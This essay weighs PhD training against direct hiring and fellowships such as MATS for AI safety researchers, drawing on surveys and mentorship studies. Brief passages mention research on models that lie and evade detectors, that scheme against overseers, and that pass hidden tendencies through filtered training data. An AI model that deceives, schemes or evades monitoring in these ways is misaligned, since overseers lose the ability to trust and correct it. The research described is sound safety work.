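Even a relaxed supervisor limits what a student can study. Wehner points out that a student probably won't pursue a good idea if the supervisor hates it. Gleave warns that many students waste the freedom they do have on safe, minor projects. One reader of Wehner's essay still advised anyone who wanted to do research to take a PhD place if they could get one. The reader called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for people who don't yet have one, and added that students can attend fellowships and other training during the degree.

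Companies limit what their researchers can publish as well as what they study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened these limits from around 2022 as they began to sell products. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Such reviews can block careful work that might frighten the public or help a competitor. A junior researcher whose paper is blocked gets less criticism from outsiders and has less evidence to show the next employer.

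PhD graduates may lose much of this freedom when they enter the job market. Ryan Carey, who described himself as a research lead, argued in a reply to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the field offered leads few attractive jobs. He said that large funders mostly wanted work on particular topics, that small grants were slow to arrive and lasted only a year, and that university jobs involved a lot of teaching and paid less than research contributors earned. Carey found it hard to encourage more people to become leads until this changed, and was tempted to leave the field.

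He proposed an organisation that would hire leads and let them pursue their own interests. L Rudolf L, another commenter, doubted that an organisation with no agenda could choose good people, because researchers judge ideas best in their own area. He suggested appointing several heads of department to choose leads in subjects they understood. Gleave agreed with Carey that funders and employers had narrow interests and little time to study unfamiliar proposals. Graduates with an original agenda therefore need to explain it quickly and clearly to people outside their group, or they may not get funding.

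### Mental health

Gleave and Wehner agree that PhD students often have poor mental health. Wehner blames difficult problems, isolation and little help. Students may work for months without encouragement, and then reviewers may reject the paper or another group may publish the same result first. Many students also put heavy pressure on themselves.

Surveys support this account. *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Katia Levecque and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 3,659 PhD students in Flanders about 12 symptoms of psychological distress. It classified 32% as at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression, a higher proportion than in three comparison groups of other highly educated people. Students' mental health was also related to their supervisor's leadership style, so a good supervisor may help protect it.

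A survey taken at one time can't show whether the PhD caused the distress. Sanna Bergvall and colleagues addressed this in *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (2024) with Swedish national records of psychiatric medication. Before starting, PhD students used such medication about as often as other highly educated people. Their use rose once the PhD began, and by the fifth year they were about 40% more likely to use it than in the year before they started. This is much stronger evidence than a one-time survey that doctoral study itself does harm, at least in Sweden.

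Neither study makes the comparison a beginner needs, between PhD students and junior staff at safety organisations. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be as badly off as PhD students, while people in more structured jobs are often better off. One reader told him that fear of depression was reason enough to avoid a PhD. He replied that much of the strain comes from doing original research with little feedback, and that people who become leads by another route will face it too. If so, direct hiring protects beginners mainly while they work on well-defined projects under someone else's direction.

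Gleave suggests that people unsure about a PhD try academic research first, through a thesis or a short job as a research assistant. Wehner thinks enjoying a master's thesis is only weak evidence that someone will enjoy a PhD, because a PhD lasts much longer and often involves a different supervisor and topic.

A student who has chosen badly can also leave. Chughtai (2024) argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that starting a PhD doesn't prevent someone from taking a better opportunity later. Before starting, Wehner promised himself he would reconsider partway through, and he says the promise helped him quit. He knows other students who he thinks should leave but haven't, partly because quitting feels like failure.

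## Does the PhD have to be about safety?

An excellent supervisor may work on machine translation or computer vision and have no interest in safety. Under the proposal, a student should still take a place with that supervisor. This is good advice only if most of what the supervisor teaches is also useful in safety research and the student actually moves to safety afterwards.

### What carries over from another AI topic

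A student who spends four years on machine translation learns to check that test sentences haven't leaked into the training data, and to remove parts of a system one at a time to find out which ones help. The student also learns to explain results to sceptical readers and, after enough failures, to predict which projects will work. Someone testing whether a model hides its abilities needs all these skills. Gleave thinks a PhD is excellent training in getting ideas to work and predicting how projects will turn out, even if nobody in the department cares about safety.

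The student would still have to learn about safety, but this may not take long. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, writes that people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need, because deep learning is a much shallower field than theirs. He thinks someone who codes well and knows first-year university mathematics can start doing research and pick up many of the ideas behind alignment as they go. If he is right, a translation researcher could learn the background in months, whereas research skill takes years.

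Judging whether a result matters for safety is harder to learn in another field. Suppose a student builds a detector that catches 95% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 5% of its honest answers. Any careful machine learning researcher could confirm both figures, but a safety researcher would also ask how often the model lies. If it lies in 100 out of a million conversations, the detector will catch about 95 lies and raise about 50,000 false alarms, far more than most teams could check. The safety researcher would also ask whether a more capable model could learn to lie without setting off the detector. A translation expert has little reason to ask this, because translation systems don't usually try to fool the people evaluating them.

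A supervisor who works on safety doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Ngo thinks newcomers overrate cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out what a person wants by observing and helping them. Stuart Russell defends this approach in his book *Human Compatible*. A student who learned from Russell and one who learned from Ngo might therefore disagree about which results matter. Students need to hear from several safety researchers, whatever their topic.

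### How far from safety can a student go?

Ngo accepts much of the reasoning behind the proposal. He writes that beginners should above all look for the best possible mentor, and that most of the best mentors don't yet work on alignment. But a PhD is long and powerful AI may arrive soon, so he wants students to make sure their mentor would be excited to supervise some alignment-relevant research. On this view, a translation expert is a good choice if they would welcome a project on whether models know when they are wrong, but not if their grant pays only for better translations.

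Ngo gave this advice in 2023, and AI safety has gained mentors since then. But mentors at companies and non-profits usually can't offer PhD places, so students may still have more professors to choose from in other areas of AI.

Gleave also accepts projects outside safety, but mainly in the first year or two, before students switch to their own safety-relevant ideas. An unrelated topic would then take up perhaps only a third of the degree.

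Some readers of his essay were stricter. One thought that people motivated by existential risk should generally do a PhD only if it contributes directly to alignment. Another said that anyone who studied something else would have "wasted most of 5 years" on loosely related work. A third pointed out that the field loses little when a student, like Stephen Casper, works on safety during the PhD. A student who works on an unrelated topic contributes to safety only later.

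By this argument, an excellent translation supervisor is a better choice than a mediocre interpretability supervisor only if the better supervision improves the student's later work enough to make up for the safety research the student would have done during the interpretability PhD.

Many students will face a less stark choice, because a lot of relevant academic research isn't labelled as safety, as 80,000 Hours notes. A professor who studies how attackers fool image classifiers may never mention existential risk, but a student in that group would learn a great deal about making models behave reliably under attack. The case for "any AI topic" is much stronger for topics like this than for, say, making advertisements more profitable.

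### Do better mentors produce better researchers?

Talented students seek out eminent supervisors, so their later success doesn't prove that the supervisors taught them much. Researchers can't randomly assign students to good and bad supervisors without risking the students' careers, so they have to look for other ways to separate the effects of teaching and selection.

The best evidence comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors, which began in 1933. Within two years, about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost nearly 60% of its mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these uneven losses to study 690 people who completed mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its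 professors.

An increase of one standard deviation in quality, roughly the difference between an average department and a clearly good one, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. These are large effects, since only 24% of students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. Selection is a much weaker explanation here than in an ordinary comparison of universities, because students hadn't chosen their departments by guessing whom the government would expel.

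Waldinger measured whole departments, so his main results don't isolate the effect of one mentor. But students whose own supervisors were highly cited suffered most from the dismissals, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department mattered a great deal to PhD students but did not affect professors' productivity. Professors have contacts elsewhere that most students lack. This supports training among excellent researchers first and moving to a less distinguished group later. But it doesn't show that the training would help someone in a new subject, because Waldinger measured success only in mathematics and academia.

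### Does good mentoring work on a new topic?

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, come closest to testing whether students can use a mentor's skills on different problems. They studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each scientist who later won a prize with others who had similar records before the prize, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. They then compared the prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize with the matched scientists' students. They reasoned that students of similar ability would have chosen both groups of mentors, since nobody yet knew who would win.

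After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated that students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves and 1.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. The two groups of students had taken their first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests they looked equally promising when they graduated.

The students who did best had moved away from their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues suggest that great mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem or frame a question, and that students can apply it to new topics. This knowledge is close to what safety researchers call research taste. The finding is the strongest support in these studies for the claim that the mentor matters more than the topic.

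But other explanations are possible. Perhaps only very able researchers can set up a successful topic of their own, in which case leaving the mentor's topic is a sign of ability rather than a cause of success. Students may have noticed qualities in a future prizewinner that the matching missed, and prize committees may favour people they know through a famous mentor. The study also left out computer science. A chemist who starts a new line of research usually stays in chemistry, where colleagues broadly agree on which results are important, while a translation researcher who moves to safety has to learn a different standard.

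The advantage also took a long time to appear. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners were cited less than the comparison group, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. If the same were true in AI, someone who started a PhD in 2027 might not benefit from an exceptional mentor until the early 2040s. AI research moves faster than chemistry, so the delay could be much shorter, but a student who expects powerful AI soon shouldn't count on the full benefit.

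In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to stay in academia and train others. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result if staying close to a mentor's topic helps people get an academic job, while leaving it helps a few of them win prizes. Neither result offers much reassurance to a student who plans to leave both the topic and academia.

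Liénard and colleagues also found that a researcher's mentor after the PhD mattered more than the PhD supervisor, and that people did better when their two mentors worked on different things. This fits a plan to do a PhD in one area of AI and then learn from a safety researcher in a fellowship or first job. However, having mentors with different interests may make success less predictable. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Those with intellectually diverse supervisors were more likely to train many PhD students later, but also more likely to train none.

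### The best mentor may not be the most famous

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It measured success by how many students each mathematician went on to train, and compared the real family tree of mentors and students with 1,000 randomly rearranged versions. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people trained 37% more students than expected. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

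Busy, established mentors may have had less time for each student, or ambitious students may have preferred mentors who were still rising. The data don't show which explanation is right, but Ma and colleagues also found that students did worse when their mentor had more students. Luís Amaral, who studied the mathematicians, told The Scientist for *New scientists, better mentors?* that a professor at the top of the field may no longer remember what it was like to start out. A student choosing between a celebrated professor with 20 students and a promising junior one with three should take this seriously.

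We can learn little from this about the choice of PhD topic, and the measure suits safety research badly. A mathematician who left university for a brilliant career in industry would probably count as a failure because they trained no PhD students, and so would most of the people the proposal is meant to send to safety organisations. Joan Lakoski or any other careers specialist might reasonably add that good mentoring involves more than producing future mentors.

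Ordinary mentoring also has much smaller effects than these studies of elite scientists suggest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a study of mentoring for female undergraduates, cites a review of 166 studies comparing students with and without mentors. Having a mentor had a correlation of 0.19 with academic success, so it accounted for less than 4% of the differences in success. Undergraduate mentoring is much less intensive than PhD supervision, but the result is still a reason not to give up a relevant topic for a supervisor who is only slightly better. The evidence supports giving it up when the supervisor is much better.

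### What does it cost to change field?

Anyone who trains on another topic has to switch to safety at some point. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied the effects of switching early, using 171,347 PhD applications to a large public research university. About 38.5% of applicants applied in a different field from their previous degree. After adjusting for grades and other differences, an average-sized switch reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Students who had switched also took longer to graduate, but they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

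These drawbacks are modest, and they should be smaller for someone moving between AI topics. Xiang and colleagues classified fields broadly, so they probably wouldn't have counted a move from machine translation to interpretability as a switch. Their results are more relevant to a physicist or biologist who wants to start an AI PhD.

Switching later may be harder, because researchers have more expertise and contacts to leave behind. Hill and colleagues, cited by Xiang and colleagues, found that scientists' research had less impact the further they moved from their past focus. The Unjournal's review of that work, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but says that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern. Even if the effect is real, it concerns citations, and a safety organisation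 might gladly accept a less-cited paper from a researcher who brings methods it lacks.

### Do people who plan to move into safety actually move?

The proposal fails if students train on another topic and then stay in it. No study seems to have followed people who began an unrelated AI PhD planning to work on safety later, so the evidence is indirect.

Most AI PhD graduates now go to companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and about 42% went into academia. In 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. This helps safety teams at AI companies, because graduates are already looking for jobs there. But most industry jobs have nothing to do with safety, and the figures don't show how many graduates wanted a safety job.

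Students' plans often change during a PhD. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann followed 854 science and engineering students at 39 American universities for *The declining interest in an academic career* (2017). A quarter of them lost interest in an academic career entirely, while 55% stayed interested. The change happened partly because students had come to want different things from work, and a shortage of academic jobs didn't explain it. The study wasn't about safety, and some of those students might have been happy to join a safety organisation. But if many students abandon the career that the people around them are pursuing, a plan to join a field that nobody in the group discusses is probably at least as likely to change.

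Money may also keep people away from safety work. Gleave warns that anyone who leaves an industry job for a PhD will take a massive pay cut, and recommends a strict budget so that spending doesn't rise with a temporary salary. A graduate who takes a well-paid AI job "for a year or two" before joining a safety non-profit would face the same problem. Joining a safety team inside an AI company is less likely to mean a large pay cut.

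Some researchers have moved into safety from other topics. Rohin Shah spent the first years of his PhD on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs), then switched to Russell's centre at Berkeley after becoming convinced that safety mattered. Samuel Bowman finished a Stanford PhD on language understanding in 2016 and became a professor at New York University. By 2022 he was at Anthropic, leading a study of how people might supervise models more capable than they are, which Ngo recommends for its methods. David Duvenaud completed a PhD on statistical modelling at Cambridge in 2014, and about nine years later took leave from the University of Toronto to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic.

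These careers show that people can use skills from other topics in safety research, sometimes at a very high level. They are weaker evidence for the proposal, because Shah changed topic during his PhD, Bowman and Duvenaud changed many years after theirs, and none of them is known for choosing an unrelated PhD as a step towards safety. People who meant to move into safety and never did are also much harder to find. One commenter on Gleave's essay suggested recruiting more people who already have PhDs, which would use their existing training without asking a beginner to stick to a plan for five years.

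### How students can stay close to safety

A student on an unrelated topic can do several things to learn what matters in safety and avoid drifting away from the field. Gleave recommends starting a reading group if others in the department are interested. In one version, a member studies a safety researcher's agenda in depth and defends it at the start of the meeting, before everyone debates it. Members can criticise the agenda freely because its author isn't in the room. In another version, people present their own half-formed ideas. Gleave wants these sessions to be low-stakes, since people easily lose heart when others reject something they have worked on for weeks.

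Students can also write down their own research agenda. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a PhD student, recommends an agenda that differs from the supervisor's and explains how the research would reduce existential risk. The guide suggests spending at least a day on a first draft and returning to it often. It says students will sometimes publish work that other people care about more than they do, because this can make people more willing to listen to them later. But students may gradually adopt other people's priorities without noticing. Rereading the agenda every few months gives them a better chance of catching this.

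Time with safety researchers is probably more useful than either, because they can correct a student's judgement. One commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advised applicants to focus more on finding supervisors with similar interests than on choosing a university. The commenter said Berkeley had historically had the most people thinking about existential safety, and also recommended Boston and Toronto. Students elsewhere can visit another university group for a few months or work from a shared safety office in Berkeley, Boston or London. *How to become an AI safety researcher* reports that many of the eleven researchers interviewed had taken part in early-career programmes, such as those at MIRI and Russell's centre.

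An internship on a safety team does even more, since the student works on a real safety problem and the team sees the student's work. It can also lead to a reference from someone safety employers trust. Xiang and colleagues found that having a recommender in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty for changing field, though the result was statistically significant on only two of their three measures. A student who leaves the internship until the final year may be too late to get a second one if the first goes badly.

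## What do the hiring and placement records show?

Programme pages, alumni surveys and first-hand accounts show that beginners can enter several leading safety organisations without a PhD, and that hundreds of people have trained through fellowships. They provide far less evidence on how many of today's research leads hold PhDs, or which route produces better researchers.

### Do employers require a PhD?

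Anthropic tells applicants to its Fellows Program that they don't need a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience. Its successful fellows have included people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The MATS fellowship also accepts people from any academic background, but its January 2026 description of an ideal technical applicant includes research experience, generally at postgraduate level.

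Fellowship rules affect who gets permanent jobs because employers hire their own fellows. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Someone without a PhD can therefore use a fellowship to get into one of the largest AI companies.

For other permanent jobs, degree requirements seem to depend on the job title. In 2024, people discussing Gleave's essay reported that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired researchers whose highest degree was a bachelor's, typically with some work or research experience. They understood that Google DeepMind had required a PhD for research scientists but not for research engineers, and one thought the company was relaxing the rule. These reports are two years old and come from a few people rather than a sample of job advertisements, so they can't show what share of safety jobs required a PhD in 2026.

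Job titles could matter to a beginner who hopes to lead research. If research scientists have more say over which projects a team pursues, an engineer without a PhD might join the right organisation and still miss the practice in choosing projects that future leads need. Asking for a PhD in an advertisement also keeps some capable people from applying, as JJ Hepburn noted in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*.

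Fellowships also attract people who already have a PhD and help them move into AI safety. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 20% of respondents had a PhD, while the highest degree was a master's for 40% and a bachelor's for 40%. MATS recorded PhDs for 20% of applicants in summer 2024 and 28% in winter 2025–26. The figure fell to 8% in summer 2026, but that programme's degree categories add up to 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the fall.

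### What backgrounds do research leads have?

80,000 Hours wrote that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but gave no count. People have become leads in several ways. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collects accounts from people whose work the grantmaker thinks is important.

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, finished a bachelor's degree at Cambridge in 2020 and gave up plans for a master's because of the pandemic. He instead spent a year on three internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. He thinks his research at the first was of little use, but the year convinced him that he could have a career in safety. Anthropic then hired him, and he worked under Chris Olah, whom he calls a fantastic mentor. Direct hiring worked very well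 for him, but it depended on an experienced researcher having time for a beginner.

Marius Hobbhahn is harder to classify, because a count of leads with PhDs would list him as not having one, although he spent part of his training on a PhD. He took a master's in machine learning and started the PhD to prepare for safety work, then began safety research on the side with a grant. He paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues.

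The grantmaker chose these examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate what share of leads have PhDs. A useful count would cover everyone who directs a research agenda at a fixed list of organisations, record unfinished PhDs separately, and include the year each person entered the field.

### How MATS grew from one mentor's experiment

MATS began with a mentoring experiment that Evan Hubinger ran in 2021 with SERI, a Stanford group. Ryan Kidd, who took part and now co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot ended up with five people. By his account, they did a six-week, part-time reading group and then two-month research projects.

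Kidd gave the organisers so many recommendations that they invited him to help run the next programme. He chose its mentors himself, mostly researchers whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same Berkeley office. That programme had about 30 participants, and MATS then got funding for 60. Kidd began to worry that choosing mentors so arbitrarily could push the field in the wrong direction, so he set up the committee of expert advisers that MATS still uses.

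MATS kept Hubinger's division of labour between mentor and organisers, but with many more mentors. By January 2026, it had supported over 500 researchers. This growth doesn't seem to have reduced the quality of fellows much. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four programmes from 2024 to early 2026. However, mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect, which would hide a gradual change.

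### What fellows do each week

A fellowship compresses several stages of a PhD into a few months. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme, from 28 September to 4 December, in which fellows normally work 40 hours a week. For projects run by Anthropic researchers, mentors present their ideas at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try out projects and look for early problems before they state their preferences, and they start their assigned project in the second week.

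After that, fellows meet their mentor every week and work mostly on their own or with other fellows. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour of the mentor's time, although some mentors may give less. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly. Halfway through, fellows traditionally write a research plan setting out the danger that worries them, how their research would reduce it and what they propose to do. They present their results at a symposium in the final week or so.

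How much fellows learn about choosing research questions depends heavily on the mentor. In one MATS group that studies scheming, where a model secretly works against its overseers, the mentors set the project's direction. A biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose projects, provided mentor and fellow agree that the project is useful and feasible. At the Alignment Research Center, fellows choose a project with their mentor and may work on several. Working in the scheming group resembles a junior job, while working with the biosecurity mentor is more like a PhD with a relaxed supervisor, but MATS would count both sets of fellows in the same placement figures.

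Anthropic's programme has also grown well beyond its small pilot, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows now spend four months on experimental research, choosing and shaping ideas that mentors pitch. They aim to produce a public result such as a paper.

Fellows can produce striking work in that time. In one project, they used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student developed the same preference, although the training data never mentioned owls. This happened only when both models came from the same base model, and harmful tendencies could spread the same way. A developer could therefore filter out every visibly bad example and still pass a harmful tendency to the student.

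Beginners who can't get into MATS or Anthropic's programme, or can't move to Berkeley or London, have less demanding options. Kidd recommends SPAR, a remote mentoring scheme that takes less time. Some MATS fellows and alumni also mentor through SPAR, which gives them early practice at training others.

### Where fellows go afterwards

The most carefully reported career figures are now rather old. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni replied (46%). Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on making AI more capable, and MATS later learned of two more, whose replies came too late to be included in the statistics.

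The missing replies make the 49% figure very uncertain. About 35 people said they had an alignment job or internship. The true figure would be 22% if none of the people who didn't reply had one, and 76% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are pleased with their careers are often more willing to answer such surveys, so the true figure may well be below 49%.

Newer figures are higher but come with less detail. In its publicity for the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Later in 2026, MATS said that 75% of pre-2026 alumni worked in the field. It didn't explain how it had traced them or how it had treated people it couldn't find. The second group includes people who had finished only recently, so the lower figure doesn't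 show that placement got worse.

MATS says its alumni have helped found more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Founders are especially valuable when supervision is scarce, because a successful new organisation creates jobs.

Nobody has reported how many fellows start PhDs. Some replies to the 2024 survey describe moves into and out of PhDs. One person was in their first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research from MATS, and another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College to build on an idea from the programme. A third was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. The number who leave safety is also uncertain. Someone at MATS has written that, in its longer-term records, eight alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities, a much less reassuring ratio than the 2024 survey implied.

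Anthropic's 35% can't be compared with these figures, because it counts only fellows who joined Anthropic. The company says it has helped many others into full-time safety work elsewhere but gives no number. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous intakes received a full-time offer, so the rate seems to have varied widely between intakes.

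### Do fellows need more than three months?

MATS's funded extension partly answers employers' complaint that three months is often too short to identify independent researchers. Reviewers assess fellows' research plans and results without knowing who the fellows are, and MATS also considers whether the mentor supports the application. It then expects extension fellows to work highly independently, which these employers want to see. About 75% of fellows continue, according to MATS, and the extension accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Someone who takes a 12-month extension will have done about 15 months of research.

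Many fellows in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that the extension was often the only stage at which they produced work an outsider could judge. Equal numbers of fellows felt they had fallen short of, met, and exceeded their original goals.

Fellows who continued into the extension were also more likely to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracked whether fellows published anything after taking part. The table separates fellows who did only the main programme from those who continued.

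| Programme | Main programme only: published | Also did an extension: published |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 | too early |

Across the first four programmes, 75% of people who did an extension had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months may have helped, but MATS also chose extension fellows for their promising work, and some people who declined an extension had probably found jobs where publishing mattered less. Only 14% of the newest group (last row) had published by May 2026, but this early count is misleading because many were still finishing their first papers.

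Besides a longer programme, a structured assessment from the mentor could help employers judge candidates. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 also suggested that every fellow should leave with one, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. An employer could then compare fellows from different mentors on the same scale. Anthropic has shortened its fellowship from six months to four. That may suit a company that can continue to observe the fellows it hires, but it gives outside employers less evidence to judge them by.

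### Why good outcomes don't prove good training

MATS deliberately admits people who are likely to succeed. "We are picking the best people," Kidd told Into AI Safety, contrasting this with picking those the programme would change most. He thinks selection contributes more to the programme's results than training does. Selecting this way makes sense if the aim is to produce research leads quickly, but it makes a high placement rate poor evidence that fellows learned much.

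Suppose a selective fellowship admits 100 people and 75 later get safety jobs, but 60 of those 75 would have got one anyway. The fellowship has added 15 people to the field. A less selective programme might place only 40 of its 100 participants, of whom 10 would have got safety jobs without it. That programme would have added 30 people, twice as many, despite its much lower placement rate.

AI Safety Camp puts beginners into project teams for a few weeks with a mentor. Evaluators hired by its organisers examined 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after attending. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, the evaluators were left with 8 who had plausibly changed career direction. Some of those 8 might have entered the field without the camp.

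Many future researchers choose safety before they reach a fellowship. In a 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter named a university group among their top four influences, while only six named MATS. MATS was still new and small, and Coefficient Giving had recruited respondents partly through groups it funded. But the result suggests that a fellowship may get credit for a decision its fellows had already made.

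Fellowships also help people in ways that have little to do with research skill. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 32 of the 123 who replied said the programme had improved their research or technical skills. Thirty said it had strengthened their CVs, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. All four benefits help people get jobs, but only better skills help them do the work. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, told Kidd about one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weak at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. They would count as successes in a placement rate if they found safety jobs.

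Failures on the other routes are even harder to see. Some PhD students never make their planned move into safety, and companies don't publish lists of junior researchers who left after a year because nobody had time to supervise them. Comparing well-known PhD graduates with well-known direct hires therefore leaves out most of the people for whom either route went badly.

The backgrounds of current leads are misleading because junior jobs used to be scarce. If 90 of the 100 people who entered the field in some early year had PhDs, and one in ten of those with and without PhDs became a lead, nine of the ten leads would have PhDs even though the degree made no difference to anyone's chances. To tell whether a PhD helps, we also need to know how many people on each route didn't become leads.

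Average outcomes may not matter much. After the summer 2023 programme, someone involved in assessing MATS thought it plausible that one to five fellows would account for most of its impact. If so, a route that places fewer people but occasionally produces an exceptional lead could be worth more than one that reliably fills junior jobs. Only a large study lasting many years could detect such a difference.

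### What would a fair comparison look like?

MATS could start by following the people it narrowly rejects. For summer 2026, it put 63 applicants on a waiting list. Each had impressed at least one mentor, so they are much more comparable to the 126 people who received offers than the other 2,000 or so applicants are. MATS could record what everyone in both groups was doing after one, three and five years, including those who had left AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had been a fellow could judge their research.

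People near the cut-off may be very similar in ability, because admissions scores are often poor at distinguishing good candidates. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on American programmes that combine a medical degree with a PhD. Nothing in the students' applications predicted how they did on the programme or how much research they did later, even when the study compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. All of those students were admitted, so the result doesn't show that rejected applicants would have done equally well. But it makes it more plausible that the last person admitted and the first person rejected differ mainly in luck.

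One programme would still be too small to give a clear answer, so it would help to combine several. If 70% of the 126 people with offers and 55% of the 63 on the waiting list had safety jobs three years later, the difference would be barely statistically significant. Some of those on the waiting list would also join a later MATS programme or another fellowship, which would make the groups more alike and the effect of MATS look smaller than it was. Recording any later training would help with this.

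This would measure the value of a fellowship, but a test of the PhD route needs people who could have taken either route. Safety organisations could record the finalists for each junior job, then follow those they hired and those who narrowly missed out and started a PhD. The study would have to measure both groups from the date of the hiring decision, because comparing new PhD graduates with new employees would ignore the years of safety research that people hired directly could do while the others were completing their PhDs. It would also have to last long enough for some of the PhD students to become leads, so a study that began with the 2026 finalists might not produce useful results until the mid-2030s.

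## How many good PhD places are there, and what does each route cost?

Universities take on far more beginners each year than safety fellowships do, but strong programmes are very hard to get into. The Computing Research Association's 2025 survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada counted 47,267 PhD applications, 5,955 acceptances and 3,140 new students, which is about one acceptance for every eight applications. The true rate is somewhat lower, because 141 departments reported acceptances and only 125 reported applications. But a person's chance of getting in somewhere is higher, since many people apply to several universities.

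The 3,140 new students work on everything from databases to robotics, but even if only a quarter joined AI groups, that would be nearly 800 people, about six times as many as received MATS offers for summer 2026. Few of these places are at the strongest universities. According to the University of Washington's *Ph.D. Admissions*, its computer science school receives over 3,500 applications a year and aims to enrol 50 to 60 students, less than 2% of applicants. Washington presumably makes more offers than that, since some people decline. Still, someone who narrowly misses MATS, which made offers to 5.7% of applicants, shouldn't expect a top PhD programme to be easier to get into.

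Both routes also favour the same people. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that applicants may struggle without clear evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers who have mentored them. It adds that a weaker programme may offer little more than freedom and funding, which leaves out the mentoring that justifies the PhD route. Application fees are around $80 per university, and the work takes between a few days and a few weeks, so a beginner can apply for PhDs and safety jobs in the same year.

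### How many professors can supervise safety research?

There seems to be no official count of professors who supervise safety research. In 2024, a reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommended a database by Arkose, a non-profit that helps AI researchers move into safety. The database listed professors with open positions, and applicants could filter it for PhD places.

The number of professors matters because each one trains few people. The Computing Research Association found that the median department produces about 0.45 new PhDs a year per tenure-track professor. At that rate, 100 professors who all supervised safety research would produce about 45 graduates a year. The proposal avoids this limit by accepting any excellent supervisor in AI.

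Few of the professors who leave computing departments go to industry, despite concern that companies are hiring away potential PhD supervisors. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* found that 90% of departments lost at least one professor in 2025. Of those departures, 39% were retirements, 38% were moves to other academic posts, and only 7.5% were to industry. AI professors may leave for companies much more often than their colleagues, and the survey may miss those who take leave or work part-time for a company.

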